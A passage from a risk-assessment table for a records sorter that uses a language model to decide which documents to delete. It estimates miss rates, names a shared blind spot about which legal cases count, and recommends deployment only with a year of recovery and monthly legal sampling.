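| Tests of the language model | No misses on 3,000 randomly chosen documents from last year's court cases, so it misses at most 0.1% (95% confidence) |
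| Both checks fail for separate reasons | 2% × 0.1% = 0.002% |
| Shared doubt | Both checks cover only cases against the company itself, and so did the staff who chose the test documents. The law may also require documents for cases between customers (1%). |
| Total risk | About 1% for each needed document, if the language model's miss rate is within its test limit |
| Meaning of the total | Mostly a 1% chance that the sorter regularly deletes one whole category of needed documents. It does not mean that the company should expect to lose one needed document in 100. |
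| Source of the doubts | Judgements by two engineers and a records manager, except for the test result |
| Best next step | Ask an outside lawyer which cases count. A better proof would lower the total by at most 0.002 percentage points. |
| Recommendation | Deploy only if staff can recover deleted documents for a year and the legal department checks a random sample every month |
| Review this statement if | Anyone changes the program, the language model or the register; a type of document becomes much more common; or either check misses a needed document |
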